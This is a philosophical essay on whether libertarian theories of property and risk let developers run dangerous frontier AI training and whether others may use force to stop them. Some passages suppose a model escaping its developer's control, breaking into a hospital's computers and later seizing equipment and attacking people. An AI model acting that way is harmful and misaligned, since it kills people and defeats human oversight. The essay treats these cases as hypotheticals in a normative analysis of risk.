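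On this view the prohibition of harmful use isn't part of ownership, but it still limits what the developer may do with the cluster. A right to exclude requires other people to keep away from the cluster, but it doesn't give the owner a liberty to do whatever it likes to people outside the building. Penner does think that owners have a liberty to use their things as they wish, but only within a general sphere that the law protects. Smith (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, explains that the right to exclude leaves most uses unspecified, while contracts, custom, public regulation and the law of torts (civil wrongs) settle the important conflicts between uses.

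The exclusion view could matter more to the question of force, because it gives everyone a duty not to interfere with other people's things, and anyone who shuts down a cluster seems to breach that duty. Penner argues that a traveller who finds a basket of apples in the woods should leave them alone, since taking them would interfere with the gatherer's plans. Rostill asks what happens if the gatherer has poisoned the apples to kill someone. Penner accepts that the duty isn't absolute, but Rostill finds it unclear whether Penner thinks the traveller's duty gives way or that there is no reason to respect the plan. Presumably the traveller may throw the apples away in either case, and the two readings differ only on whether the gatherer has any complaint afterwards.

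A frontier developer, however, is closer to a gatherer who means to sell good apples than to a poisoner, though some of the pickers warn that the basket may be poisonous. Neither Penner's theory nor Honoré's includes a threshold for how likely the poison must be before the traveller may act, so the dispute remains at step 5 under the exclusion view too.

Penner's account of property weakens the owner's claim to rent. In that account, ownership includes a right to give but not a right to sell, because bargaining serves a separate interest in cooperating with others. SpaceX's income from its chips would then depend on freedom of contract as well as on property. Someone who objects to the remote-access rule because it costs owners rent would have to defend that freedom separately.

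### Releasing a model's weights

A developer's control over its model depends partly on whether it publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. While the weights stay on servers the developer controls, it can turn away customers, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it does little to stop people the developer can't identify or sue.

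Publishing a model's weights gives up control, as selling a knife does. But a knife's buyer takes over the knife and the duty not to misuse it, whereas publishing weights gives copies to an unknown number of people while the developer keeps its own. Property theories designed for land and goods fit this case badly. Rostill notes that Penner now thinks owning an intangible thing, such as a debt, involves no separate right to exclude, only an underlying right and powers to deal with it.

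The ninth incident can be read as a prohibition of harmful use or as a duty to prevent harm, and whether a release breaches it depends on the reading. The prohibition covers only what owners do themselves, so if a stranger uses published weights to design a weapon, the harmful use is the stranger's. The duty to prevent harm is broader, in the way that someone who leaves a loaded gun on a park bench is still to blame even though they no longer have it. This broader duty is more plausible for dangerous things, and it requires a developer to deal with the danger before release, because the developer will have little power to do so later. Many releases would meet this duty because the models are weak and add little to what people can already do.

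US export law briefly treated some model weights as dangerous. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce the framework, and that the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights. This leaves chip owners with more of the responsibility for limiting dangerous use. A very large model needs many chips to run, so a cloud company can still refuse to host a dangerous user after the developer has lost control of the weights.

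## Nozick's dangerous factory and the problem of risk

If owning chips gives nobody a right to use them harmfully, the developer's defence depends on step 5, the claim that imposing a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick examines that claim in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, as part of a wider puzzle about boundary crossings. He rejects both a strict rule that forbids every crossing without permission and a lenient rule that lets anyone cross who pays for the damage afterwards.

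### Why paying the victim is not always enough

Full compensation, as Nozick defines it, leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened, but it may still be unfair. Suppose a film crew would pay up to $500 to use a farmer's field for a day, and the farmer would accept as little as $100. If they bargained, they would settle somewhere in between and both would gain. If the crew may use the field without asking and pay full compensation, the farmer gets $100 and the crew keeps the whole $400 gain. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, replies that a somewhat larger payment would fix this, so the unfairness is no reason to forbid the crossing.

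Nozick's other main argument concerns fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will be afraid all month. Even when attackers pay their victims in full, everyone else is left frightened and uncompensated, so the public has an interest in banning assault outright. The argument covers only some boundary crossings, because borrowing someone's car without asking and paying for it afterwards doesn't cause this kind of fear.

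Sobel doubts that people's fear of an act can show that it violates their rights. Libertarians think nobody can be forced to rescue a person who has fallen down a well. People may reasonably fear being left there, yet libertarians don't conclude that refusing to help violates anyone's rights. The objection seems right, but it matters less when the harm is death. Nobody can compensate the dead, so payment wouldn't make a killing permissible even if people felt no fear.

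The strict rule, which punishes every crossing without consent, fails for different reasons. It would punish accidents, and even careful people could never be sure of avoiding punishment. Consent is also sometimes impossible to get, because nobody knows in advance who the victim will be or because the victim is, for example, spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Nozick therefore allows some crossings without consent if the victim is compensated afterward, where asking would cost too much and the act isn't one that people dread. He admits that he has no precise principle for how large the benefits must be.

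A training run clearly meets the condition about the difficulty of getting consent, since no company could negotiate with eight billion people. But if the run might kill them, it fails the other conditions, because people dread being killed and nobody could compensate them afterwards. The difficulty of getting consent can excuse an airline whose planes disturb people who live near an airport, provided the airline pays for soundproofing and for the fall in the value of their homes, but it doesn't mean that eight billion people have consented to a risk of death.

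### How small a risk violates a right

Nearly everyone agrees that killing a person violates their rights and that driving past them at a safe speed does not, even though driving carries a small chance of killing them. Nozick asks how small the chance of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates rights.

One answer is a cut-off based on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. An act would violate someone's rights if its expected harm to that person reached a set value. Nozick gives no figures, but the problem is easier to see with some. Let the cut-off be the harm done by the smallest theft, say one cent, and let a death count as a loss of $10 million. The cut-off is then the probability *p* at which

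*p* × $10,000,000 = $0.01

so *p* is one in a billion. Any act that exposes a person to a greater risk of death than that is forbidden.

This rules out most ordinary activities. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagines a Sunday drive for pleasure that puts Jones, who lives near the road, at a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected harm to Jones is $10, a thousand times the limit. A training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would carry the same expected harm to Jones. Raising the limit above $10 to permit the drive would also permit the training run and imply that a thief who takes $5 violates nobody's rights.

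Nozick rejects the cut-off for that last reason. In his natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no smallest harm from which to derive a limit. Without a limit, even the tiniest risk seems to violate rights. He finds it hard to imagine how the tradition could draw the line in a principled way. In a footnote, he suggests that it may be a mistake to start from probabilities and that some other feature of risky acts might determine where the line belongs, but he knows of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

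The difficulty does little to help a frontier developer. On the same figures, Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade amounts to an expected harm of over $1 million for each person alive. That estimate covers many systems from many companies, so it is little guide to the risk of any single training run. Still, a line between permitted and forbidden risks could be very unclear about Sunday drives and still clearly forbid risks of that size.

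### Paying the victims or everyone exposed

Since no theory had fixed the line, Nozick set out three ways of treating an act that risks crossing someone's boundary:

1. Prohibit it, and punish anyone who does it, even if they offer compensation or the act turns out to harm nobody.
2. Permit it if whoever does it compensates the people whose boundaries it actually crosses.
3. Permit it if whoever does it compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not any harm follows.

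The third option makes sense if exposing people to a risk already crosses their boundaries, perhaps because it frightens them. The second is much cheaper to run, since most risky acts harm nobody and so require no payment. Nozick shows that people could turn either option into the other. Under the third, they could pool their payments and give the money to the eventual victims. Under the second, a person could sell the right to any compensation their estate would receive if the risk killed them, and so have some of the money while alive.

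The second option is worthless if the risk is human extinction. A developer could promise to compensate every victim without setting aside any money, because nobody would be left to collect. Nobody would buy a victim's right to compensation either, since the buyer would also die. The option works better for smaller disasters. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, the developer could compensate the survivors if it had enough money. Nozick worries about people who take risks they couldn't afford to pay for, and a company whose product might kill millions is an extreme case. Under the third option, people would at least get the money in time, and the AI researcher Nate Soares has proposed that developers pay everyone they endanger.

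Nozick discusses a simpler proposal from the legal scholar Charles Fried. People would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each gains the freedom to drive, build and travel in return for granting it to others. This pool of risks needs no payments. Nozick thinks it far less cumbersome than paying for each risk, but less fair. A child who dies in traffic, for example, has borne the risks of the pool without ever having had the chance to impose any.

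Sobel reports an objection from the philosopher Peter Railton that people impose very unequal risks on one another. Frontier AI is an extreme case, because a few companies would expose eight billion people to a risk, and almost none of those people could impose anything comparable in return. In Fried's bargain, people receive the same liberty that they grant. The useful AI systems that a developer might offer the public in exchange don't meet this condition, because using a chatbot doesn't give someone a liberty to endanger humanity.

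### The epileptic driver, the gunman and the factory

Nozick leans towards the second and third options for many risks, but he also thinks people may prohibit some risky acts altogether. Prohibition creates a new unfairness, because a person with epilepsy who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone would have to pay for taxis so that others could feel safer. Nozick's principle of compensation requires the people who gain this safety to make up for the disadvantage they impose.

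The principle, stated that broadly, would require payments that nobody thinks are due. If a man plays Russian roulette with a revolver pointed at someone else's head, his target may stop him and owes him nothing. Nozick then describes a manufacturer who wants to use a process that is efficient but very risky, though harmless if all goes well. He asks whether neighbours who forbid the process must compensate the factory's owner for the lost profit, and answers, "Surely not."

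The factory is the closest case in the book to a dangerous training run, and it counts heavily against step 6. Nozick assumes that the neighbours may stop the owner, and asks only whether they owe him anything for stopping him. Later in the chapter he writes that he has rejected the view that prohibiting risky activities is illegitimate. His position doesn't require the process to violate the neighbours' rights before anything goes wrong, so step 6 could be false even if step 5 is true.

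Nozick argues that the neighbours can have a right to forbid the process on condition that they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. This is an alternative to the view that they either have a right to forbid it and owe nothing, or have no such right and should leave people alone. He also denies that they should have to bargain with the owner, as they would for anything else they wanted from him. A normal purchase, he argues, leaves the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with them. Someone who pays a neighbour not to endanger them gets only what they would have had if the neighbour didn't exist, as with a payment to a protection racket. So a person who gives up a dangerous activity can claim at most compensation for what they lose from the ban, not the price they could have extracted by threatening to carry on.

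On this reasoning, a company barred from training its most powerful model is usually owed no compensation. It can still sell its existing models and build safer ones, much as the manufacturer can still use other processes. Nozick concedes that someone who could earn a living only by using the dangerous process should perhaps be compensated, but few AI engineers are in that position. A ban that covered ordinary computing would be different, because a hobbyist who had to switch off a home server would be barred from something most people are free to do.

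#### How to classify a training run

At first Nozick separates the driver from the gunman and the manufacturer by the kind of act each performs. Nearly everyone drives, but hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on other people or uses an especially dangerous industrial process. Then he notices that this classification depends on how the act is described. Russian roulette is a dangerous way of "having fun", and the risky process is a dangerous way of "earning a living". Similarly, a developer can call a training run software development, which millions of people do, while a critic can call it building a system that may escape human control, which very few do.

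Nozick's solution is to look at the loss instead of the act, and ask whether a ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but keeps other good ones isn't disadvantaged, even if everyone else's best option happens to be safe. This test works fairly well for AI developers too, because whether their investors have lost something people normally have doesn't depend on how a training run is described.

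The repair settles who gets paid, but it doesn't show when a risk is serious enough to forbid, and Nozick never supplies a standard for that. The factory looks like an easy case because he describes the process as very risky, but Hubinger and the sceptics dispute whether the next training run is also very risky.

Nozick comes closest to a standard at the start of the next chapter, when he discusses people who punish wrongdoers on their own authority. If such a person judged guilt by consulting tea leaves, others could stop him even if he used this method only once in ten years. Nozick also considers prohibiting a method merely because nobody knows it to be safe. Applied to training runs, that idea would require the developer to produce evidence of safety, which is the reverse of the rule in Montana's Act. But he was writing about punishment, where a person can usually wait for a more reliable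 procedure, and he might not have extended the idea to all new technology.

#### The catastrophe he declined to discuss

The passage in the book most relevant to a danger to everyone is the footnote in which Nozick leaves open an exception for "catastrophic moral horror" and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz points out that Nozick never explains what such a horror would be. Rabinowitz wonders whether even an anarchist could use the exception, by arguing that states tend towards catastrophe in the long run and that people may therefore use force to stop a state from forming.

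Human extinction is a catastrophe on any definition, but the footnote doesn't cover a catastrophe that is only possible. A developer could also cite the exception, claiming to need a powerful AI system to prevent another disaster, such as an engineered plague. Both sides would then be arguing about probabilities again.

### Whether Lockean rights forbid nearly everything

Railton turned Nozick's difficulty into an objection to the whole Lockean tradition. Badhwar's *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?* describes Railton's example of a gardener who sprays lettuce with an insecticide. The spray drifts next door, where a neighbour breathes it in and develops a nervous disorder. According to Railton, a Lockean must say that the gardener wrongfully crossed a boundary, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm. If so, almost anything a person does near other people might violate their rights,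 and a theory meant to protect liberty would leave people very little of it.

Badhwar replies that nobody can have a duty to avoid doing something they don't know they are doing. Someone blown into a stranger's house by the wind has not invaded it. On her account, an intrusion violates rights only if the person intended it, could have foreseen it or was negligent. The gardener therefore violates no rights, but frontier developers can't use the same defence, because some of their own researchers have publicly predicted the harm.

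Sobel argued that a person who can foresee a harm may defend themselves against it even if the one causing it can't foresee it, and he took this as a sign that the act threatens the person's rights. Badhwar accepts that they may defend themselves but rejects his conclusion, because people may also protect themselves against tornadoes and wild animals, which violate nobody's rights. They disagree about step 5 but agree on step 6, at least where the harm really is coming, because both allow people to protect themselves whether or not the other party has done anything wrong.

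#### Treating a pin like a kidney

Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, traces the problem of risk to two assumptions. One is that no harm is too small to infringe a right. The other is that it takes as much good to justify a trivial infringement as a terrible one. Together they imply that flying a plane over someone's house, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing into them, is as hard to justify as taking their kidney. He calls this failure to separate serious from trivial infringements the conflation problem.

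Sobel thinks paying people doesn't solve the problem of risk. He imagines a very rich man, modelled on Howard Hughes, who is so afraid of contamination that no sum would make him accept slightly dirtier air. If a boundary crossing is permissible only when payment leaves each person satisfied, this man can shut down most of industry. The same rule would give a veto over frontier AI to anyone who wouldn't accept money for a share of the risk. It would also allow a veto over ordinary products such as toasters, which counts against the rule even if a veto over AI may sound welcome.

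Sobel's own solution is to give up the second assumption. A person may borrow a stranger's tennis racket without asking in order to save a life, but may not take the stranger's kidney for the same purpose, because the kidney matters far more to its owner. Sobel suggests, purely as an illustration, that an act that does someone *N* units of harm by infringing their rights might need to produce at least 20*N* units of good. Small benefits could then justify small risks.

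McCarthy reaches a similar view from the opposite direction. He argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, so step 5 is false. To explain why this right would not forbid driving, he uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that infringing a right is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. The benefits of an ordinary drive easily outweigh a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a passer-by, but the benefits of exposing someone to high levels of radiation for no particular reason do not outweigh the risk to that person.

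This right also explains when force is permissible. Nobody may break into a neighbour's kitchen to stop them from lighting a gas stove, even though the stove puts the whole building at slight risk. McCarthy explains this by arguing that people may use proportionate force only against impermissible infringements, and lighting a stove is permissible. So whether anyone may forcibly stop a training run depends on whether the run is permissible, which depends largely on how much good it can be expected to do.

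#### Elbow room

Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, defends the older view that only real intrusions violate rights, but narrows what counts as one so that ordinary activities remain permissible. In his essay "Elbow-Room for Rights", as Badhwar summarises it, Mack argues that a sensible account of rights won't treat harmless or negligible intrusions as boundary crossings if people can't exercise their own rights without them. He draws on *Bamford v Turnley*, an English nuisance case from 1862, in which the court accepted annoyances such as burning leaves and emptying cesspools as part of the common and necessary use of land. Doing the same things out of malice isn't permissible.

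Mack's argument is attractive because it derives the limits of rights from their purpose. If rights exist so that people can live their own lives, nobody can have a right that would stop everyone else from living theirs. The argument also gives a fairly clear answer about AI. The training run falls outside the elbow room that Mack describes, because it could kill people rather than annoy them, and because people could go on living as they choose if nobody ever trained another frontier model.

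### Replies that would permit a risk to everyone

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, and most of their examples concern risks to one person or a neighbourhood. Some of the replies that would permit driving and flying would also permit an AI training run that might kill everyone.

The clearest case is an exemption for low probabilities. Vallentyne, with the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, lists it among several ways to soften self-ownership, and Sobel notes that Mack, in a different essay from the one on elbow room, also suggests that small risks shouldn't count. An exemption for risks up to one in a million, enough to cover McCarthy's Sunday drive, would also cover a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, although the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Sobel makes the same point about a carcinogen that has a one-in-a-billion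 chance of killing each person who inhales it. Each person faces the same risk whether it is released near one person or among a billion, yet the two releases are very different.

Exempting low-risk acts one at a time also fails to limit their combined risk. If developers carried out a thousand training runs, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent, close to Hubinger's estimate. A rule that exempted risks of one in 10,000 would allow all of these runs.

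McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. He can dump it in a pond, which exposes one neighbour to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, or pour it into a river, which exposes a million people to a risk of one in a million each. If the pond is impermissible, the river surely is too, and McCarthy explains this by proposing that the rights of the million people somehow combine into a stronger constraint. He admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights combine. But without some such theory, a philosophy of rights cannot account for why a danger to all of humanity is worse than the same danger to one person.

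A sliding scale that adds up the risks to everyone doesn't have this defect, though it might still permit a training run. A run with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would kill 80 million people in expectation, so on Sobel's illustrative ratio it would need to do as much good as saving 1.6 billion. At 5 percent, it would need to do as much good as saving everyone now alive. Some advocates of AI expect enormous benefits, and a developer who could show that these were likely might meet the test if the risk were low. McCarthy leaves room for a stricter view, on which some burdens are so great that no amount of good could justify imposing them.

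The scale also depends on who decides how bad an infringement is. Sobel argues that, on a self-ownership view, its severity must reflect what the owner cares about. A dying patient who hopes that AI will find a cure may not mind the risk much, and would then have a weaker claim against the developer than a healthy parent who minds it a lot.

The sliding scale seems the most plausible of these replies, since it explains why driving is permissible and still gives weight to small risks to billions of people. But a developer who relies on it has given up the argument from ownership, because the scale permits a risk only after someone has weighed the benefits of AI against its dangers.

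Nozick's method makes it hard to say who that someone should be. Rabinowitz (1978), in a thesis also called *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argues that Nozick wrongly treats each risky act as an isolated event between one person who creates a risk and another who bears it. In practice, nearly everyone does both, and the dangers come from many people at once. Rabinowitz concludes that a community needs public rules about who may take which risks, and probably democratic procedures for choosing who makes and enforces them. Nozick noticed that deciding which of many small risks to allow seems to require a central authority, which people without a government don't have. A democratic procedure would suit frontier AI better than it suits the factory, because an AI developer can't identify a few neighbours to settle with. But the people at risk live in every country, and no existing legislature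 represents them all.

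## Rothbard's polluter and the claim that risk is not aggression

Rabinowitz wanted public rules about who may take which risks. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private courts and protection companies to replace the state, thought nobody had a right to make such rules. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argued that a risk of harm alone never entitles a polluter's neighbours to use force, including a court order. This argument is the best support for step 5.

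### Overt acts and the proper burden of risk

Rothbard starts from self-ownership and Locke's account of how people come to own land. From these he derives a single prohibition, against physically invading another person's body or justly acquired property. Other harms don't violate it. For example, someone who sells a better razor blade may ruin a rival, but the rival has no right to the money customers used to spend on the old blades.

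Rothbard allows people to defend themselves before a blow lands, but only once an "overt act" has begun an attack. He imagines a nervous man who sees Jones frowning at him from across the street, sincerely believes that Jones is about to shoot, and shoots first. The nervous man is the aggressor, because frowning doesn't begin an attack. If Jones had pulled out a gun and pointed it at him, the man could have fired in self-defense. Rothbard borrows a test from the legal scholar Randy Barnett, which requires the act to be "more than 'risky'", to go beyond remote preparation and to tend directly to accomplish the crime.

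Rothbard accepts that this rule leaves people exposed to dangers that haven't yet become attacks. Each person carries a "proper burden of risk", the risk that comes with having a body and property of one's own. People may buy insurance or pay someone else to take the risk, but they may not force others to reduce it. His first reason is that the law can only shift risk, not reduce it. Waiting for an overt act makes people less safe from attackers but safer from frightened neighbours who might attack them in supposed self-defence. His second reason is that risk is subjective, so nobody can compare or add up different people's risks, and a government has no social total to reduce.

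If Rothbard is right, Nozick's problem of where to set the threshold disappears, because imposing a risk of harm does not violate rights at any probability, whether one in a billion or Hubinger's 10 percent.

Neither reason is strong enough to support the rule that Rothbard builds on it. Stopping a training run does burden the developer, which loses money and may have been harmless all along. But that burden is much smaller than a risk of death for everyone else, so it matters which of them the law protects. Rothbard would object that nobody can make that comparison, but he makes similar ones himself. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, which Mises Daily republished from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he argues that people can measure risk only where similar random events repeat many times, as in roulette. In the same essay he judges the risks of state tyranny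 to be "far greater" than those of a few unreliable protection agencies. That judgement doesn't meet his condition either, so he can't consistently use the condition to rule out Hubinger's rough judgement about AI.

### What a victim has to prove

Rothbard allows a victim of pollution to get damages and a court order against the polluter, on six conditions:

1. The polluter has no easement, meaning a right to pollute that it earned by starting before anyone developed the land around it.
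2. If people can't see, smell or otherwise sense the pollutant, the victim proves that it did actual harm.
3. The burden of proof is on the victim.
4. The victim proves a strict chain of causes from this polluter to this injury.
5. The proof is beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal convictions.
6. Only the people who committed the act are liable, so an employer doesn't pay for what an employee did unless the employer ordered it.

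A victim who meets all six conditions wins even if the polluter took every reasonable precaution. But the conditions are very hard to meet. Rothbard says that higher rates of lung cancer among smokers do not prove that smoking causes it, let alone that it caused a particular person's cancer.

He also rejects the other ways a society might control a danger. He argues that legislatures may not pass safety rules, because these restrict people who have invaded nobody. He would make a builder pay if a building collapses, but he opposes building codes because they impose costs on builders whose buildings are still standing. He would also bar public officials from prosecuting on behalf of society, and let only the victims, or their heirs and others to whom they have passed their claims, sue.

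Rothbard had earlier been much stricter. In his book *For a New Liberty*, he wanted courts to ban all air pollution, and he compared complaints about the cost to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive. The economist Bryan Caplan, on his blog Bet On It, asks whether a total ban would make breathing an act of aggression, since people breathe out carbon dioxide on one another without permission. He thinks the 1982 essay "completely vitiated" the earlier position in practice. If a million people pollute at once, no victim can prove which of them caused an injury, so all of them can keep polluting. Caplan concludes that Rothbard swung between two extremes because pollution is a matter of degree and his theory doesn't allow for degrees.

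The philosopher Matt Zwolinski raises the same problem in *Libertarianism and Pollution*. If factory smoke is an invasion, so is smoke from a neighbour's fireplace. He quotes the economist David Friedman, who noted that if aiming a powerful laser beam at someone's land violates their rights, an absolute rule must also forbid shining a flashlight on it. Rothbard had tried to limit these implications by arguing that radio waves don't invade land because they don't interfere with the owner's use or enjoyment of it. Zwolinski asks who decides that, if not the owner. Rothbard believed that value is subjective, so he has little basis for telling someone who dreads radio waves that they aren't suffering.

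A person who can't sleep for fear of AI might make the same complaint about a training run. Rothbard would reject it, because he thinks fear supports a claim only when it results from a physical invasion or an overt act that imminently threatens an invasion. His position is consistent, but it gives no weight to the kind of fear that Nozick thought justified banning some acts outright.

### A developer before and after a disaster

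Rothbard's essay doesn't discuss AI, so applying his conditions to a frontier developer extends them.

Suppose first that a developer is about to start a large training run and nothing has gone wrong. The developer has invaded nobody, so it doesn't need an easement to endanger people, though it has none because they were here first. Nobody can sue, because there is no injury to prove. A compute cap, a licence or a compulsory safety test would be illegitimate for the same reason as a building code. Even Montana's Act would give the state too much power, since it allows restrictions that serve a compelling interest.

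The doctrine also holds people liable for using force against someone who wasn't a threat, even if they had good reason to think otherwise. Rothbard discusses *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), in which a shopkeeper threatened by a rioting mob shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help. An appeals court excused the shopkeeper because his mistake was reasonable. Rothbard thought he should have paid anyway, because he had shot a man who wasn't attacking him. By the same reasoning, someone who sabotaged a data centre that would never have hurt anyone would be liable, however good their reasons for worrying.

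Suppose a model under test breaks into a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Nobody can see or smell the intrusion, but the death is an actual harm. The break-in might be traceable to the model through computer logs, but the family would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the break-in, and not the patient's illness, caused the death.

The family would then have to show who committed the act. If a criminal told the model to attack the hospital, the developer would probably not be liable, because Rothbard held that drivers, not carmakers, are responsible for exhaust fumes. If nobody told it to, the family could draw some support from a footnote in his essay, where he writes that owners are liable for dogs and cattle that wander onto a neighbour's land because the animals are domesticated. A court could treat a model that escapes its developer's control in the same way. But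 Rothbard also denied that a corporation can act at all, so the family might have to sue the engineers who ran the test or the managers who ordered it, who probably couldn't pay as much as the company could.

Some of Rothbard's followers think his test excuses too many people. In *Causation and Responsibility*, Mortellaro discusses the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe's example of an employer who orders a worker to come to him, knowing that a hidden trap lies on the way. The worker falls in. The employer has only spoken, so there is no overt invasion, yet Mortellaro agrees with Hoppe that he is an aggressor. Mortellaro adds that two acts that are harmless separately can together be a murder, such as aiming a gun at a blind man who can't perceive the threat and then pulling the trigger. By the same reasoning, training a model and connecting it to the internet might together be an aggression even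 if neither is one alone. Hoppe also requires fault, which includes negligence, so a developer that ignored good warnings would be easier to blame than one that had none. These arguments make more people liable for harm, but they don't help anyone stop a training run that has not yet hurt people.

In the last case, a model kills a large part of humanity. Under Rothbard's doctrine, the developer's staff would have committed an enormous aggression, and their precautions would be no defence. Any survivors could sue for far more than anyone could pay. If nobody survived, there would be no victim or heir to sue and no court to hear the case, and Rothbard has ruled out every authority that could have acted earlier.

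That leaves self-defence while the attack is under way, which Rothbard permits broadly. Victims may assume that any attack on their person is deadly and may use deadly force in return. Once an AI system began seizing equipment or attacking people, anyone could shut down its servers. Waiting for an overt act is a reasonable rule for gunmen, because someone who sees a gun come out may still be able to duck, run or shoot. But if an AI system's makers have lost control of it, its first overt act might come after people have lost the ability to respond. So the doctrine protects the developer throughout the period when stopping it would be easiest.

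### Whether controlling risk leads to tyranny

Rothbard argued that allowing force against merely risky activities is worse than waiting, though he didn't claim that waiting is safe. Once such force is allowed, he wrote in his reply to Nozick, "the sky is then the limit". In his examples, a government could ban alcohol because drunk people commit more crimes and cause more road accidents, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. It could lock up all Black teenage boys because of crime statistics, and compensate them with playgrounds and training in a trade. He saw no principle that would stop Nozick's minimal state from becoming a totalitarian one.

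These examples are a good warning against judging people by statistics, but they differ from a ban on a dangerous training run. The teenagers would lose their freedom because of what other people had done, whereas a developer would lose only the use of one process because of what that process might do, and nobody would be detained. A rule that permitted force only against a specific act that endangers others would exclude Rothbard's detention camp. It would not exclude Prohibition so easily, since drinking is also an act, so people who fear that governments will stretch the word "risk" to cover home computers have some historical grounds.

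Warren (2026), a philosopher at Stanford, defends Rothbard's charge in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*. Warren first objects that Nozick allows force against methods of enforcing justice merely because nobody knows them to be safe. Almost anything new, including an AI training run, would fail that test.

Warren also objects that Nozick blurs the difference in kind between starting to cross a boundary and only making a crossing more likely. An armed robber forcing his way into a house does the first, even though his gun might not be loaded, while known robbers who meet for pizza do only the second. Warren calls the first kind of act aggressive, in the everyday sense, and thinks it triggers the ordinary right of self-defence. He refuses to define aggression by a threshold of probability, so he avoids the arithmetic problem that defeats Nozick's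 view.

This distinction also answers an objection that Zwolinski makes in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*. Like Nozick, Zwolinski imagines someone playing Russian roulette on another person. He argues that the non-aggression principle must either forbid all risks or permit every risk until it causes harm. George H. Smith, in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, replies that pointing the gun is already a threat, however many bullets are in it, while road and air accidents belong to a different category. He says people who don't want a plane to crash into their house can move somewhere safer. Smith is right about the revolver, but his advice about planes doesn't apply to a danger that covers the whole planet, because nowhere is safer.

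Warren concedes in a footnote that his account would not obviously cover bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. This seriously weakens any defense of AI developers based on his account, because a training run is much more like a dangerous experiment than like a meeting over pizza. Few people think the police should wait for a drunk driver to crash before stopping him, even though he intends no harm.

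In another footnote, Warren says that killing a mad scientist to save the world is permissible, but torturing an innocent child to save the world from Martian blackmailers is not. He thinks the idea of aggressive action can explain much of this difference. He also says that natural-rights theorists disagree about the case of "Professor Evil", who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button.

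Unlike Professor Evil, a frontier developer hopes that its product will be useful and safe. But on Rothbard's principles, good intentions don't settle whether it is an aggressor. In one of his cases, a man defending himself against an attacker misses and hits a bystander. Rothbard says the bystander, given time, would have had every right to shoot the man first, although the man meant him no harm. Barnett likewise withdrew the part of his test that required an intention to commit a crime. The developer therefore differs from Professor Evil mainly in the uncertainty about what its machine will do, and about whether starting it is more like firing a shot or buying a gun. Warren's account leaves open how sure people must be that a machine would destroy the world before they may treat its builder as an aggressor. If being fairly sure is enough, the test for aggression still depends on a probability.

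### Private nuclear weapons

A rule against intervening because of risk alone seems to allow a private citizen to keep a hydrogen bomb in the basement. The owner has not invaded anyone, and Rothbard wrote in his 1982 essay that merely possessing a weapon is not an assault.

Yet Rothbard had condemned nuclear weapons in *War, Peace, and the State* (1963). A person can aim a bow or a rifle at an aggressor alone, but a nuclear bomb kills everyone nearby, so nobody can use one without murdering innocent people. He concluded that the weapons' "very existence must be condemned" and that disarmament was the highest political good of the age. He wrote that killing on a scale that threatened human survival was the worst crime anyone could commit. In *For a New Liberty* he called for joint worldwide disarmament, partly because an accident or a madman in power could upset the balance of terror.

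An accident is a risk, so this seems to conflict with the rule that risk never matters. The two can be reconciled, since Rothbard was writing mainly about governments, which threaten one another with their bombs, and he counted threats as aggression. He also asked citizens to press their governments to disarm, which is different from saying that anyone may seize a bomb from a peaceful owner. But a Rothbardian who wants to allow that seizure needs an argument that doesn't rely on an overt act.

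Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, supply one. Their test is whether the owner can confine a weapon's harm to the guilty. A bazooka passes this test, but a hydrogen bomb in a city does not, so people may prohibit the bomb before anyone sets it off. The result depends on how crowded the place is. If Jupiter had only a thousand inhabitants, spread evenly over the planet, each could keep an atom bomb at home. In a world as crowded as a full phone booth, even pistols might be illegal. Block and Block consider it an offence in itself to keep a device that could kill everyone on Earth.

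They apply this even to a collector who wants an armed bomb only to contemplate it as art, though the collector may display the empty casing. Where perceptions matter, they give more weight to those of reasonable neighbours than to the owner's.

### A bomb, a factory or neither

If a powerful AI model is like a hydrogen bomb, this argument lets people prohibit it in advance. But Block and Block argue that nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses should stay legal, even though an accident at one could do unlimited damage. These aren't weapons, and a ban on everything whose worst failure might hurt bystanders would also ground all aircraft. A model built to write software and answer questions seems to belong with the laboratories. On their view, a company may build such a model, but not one designed to destroy cities.

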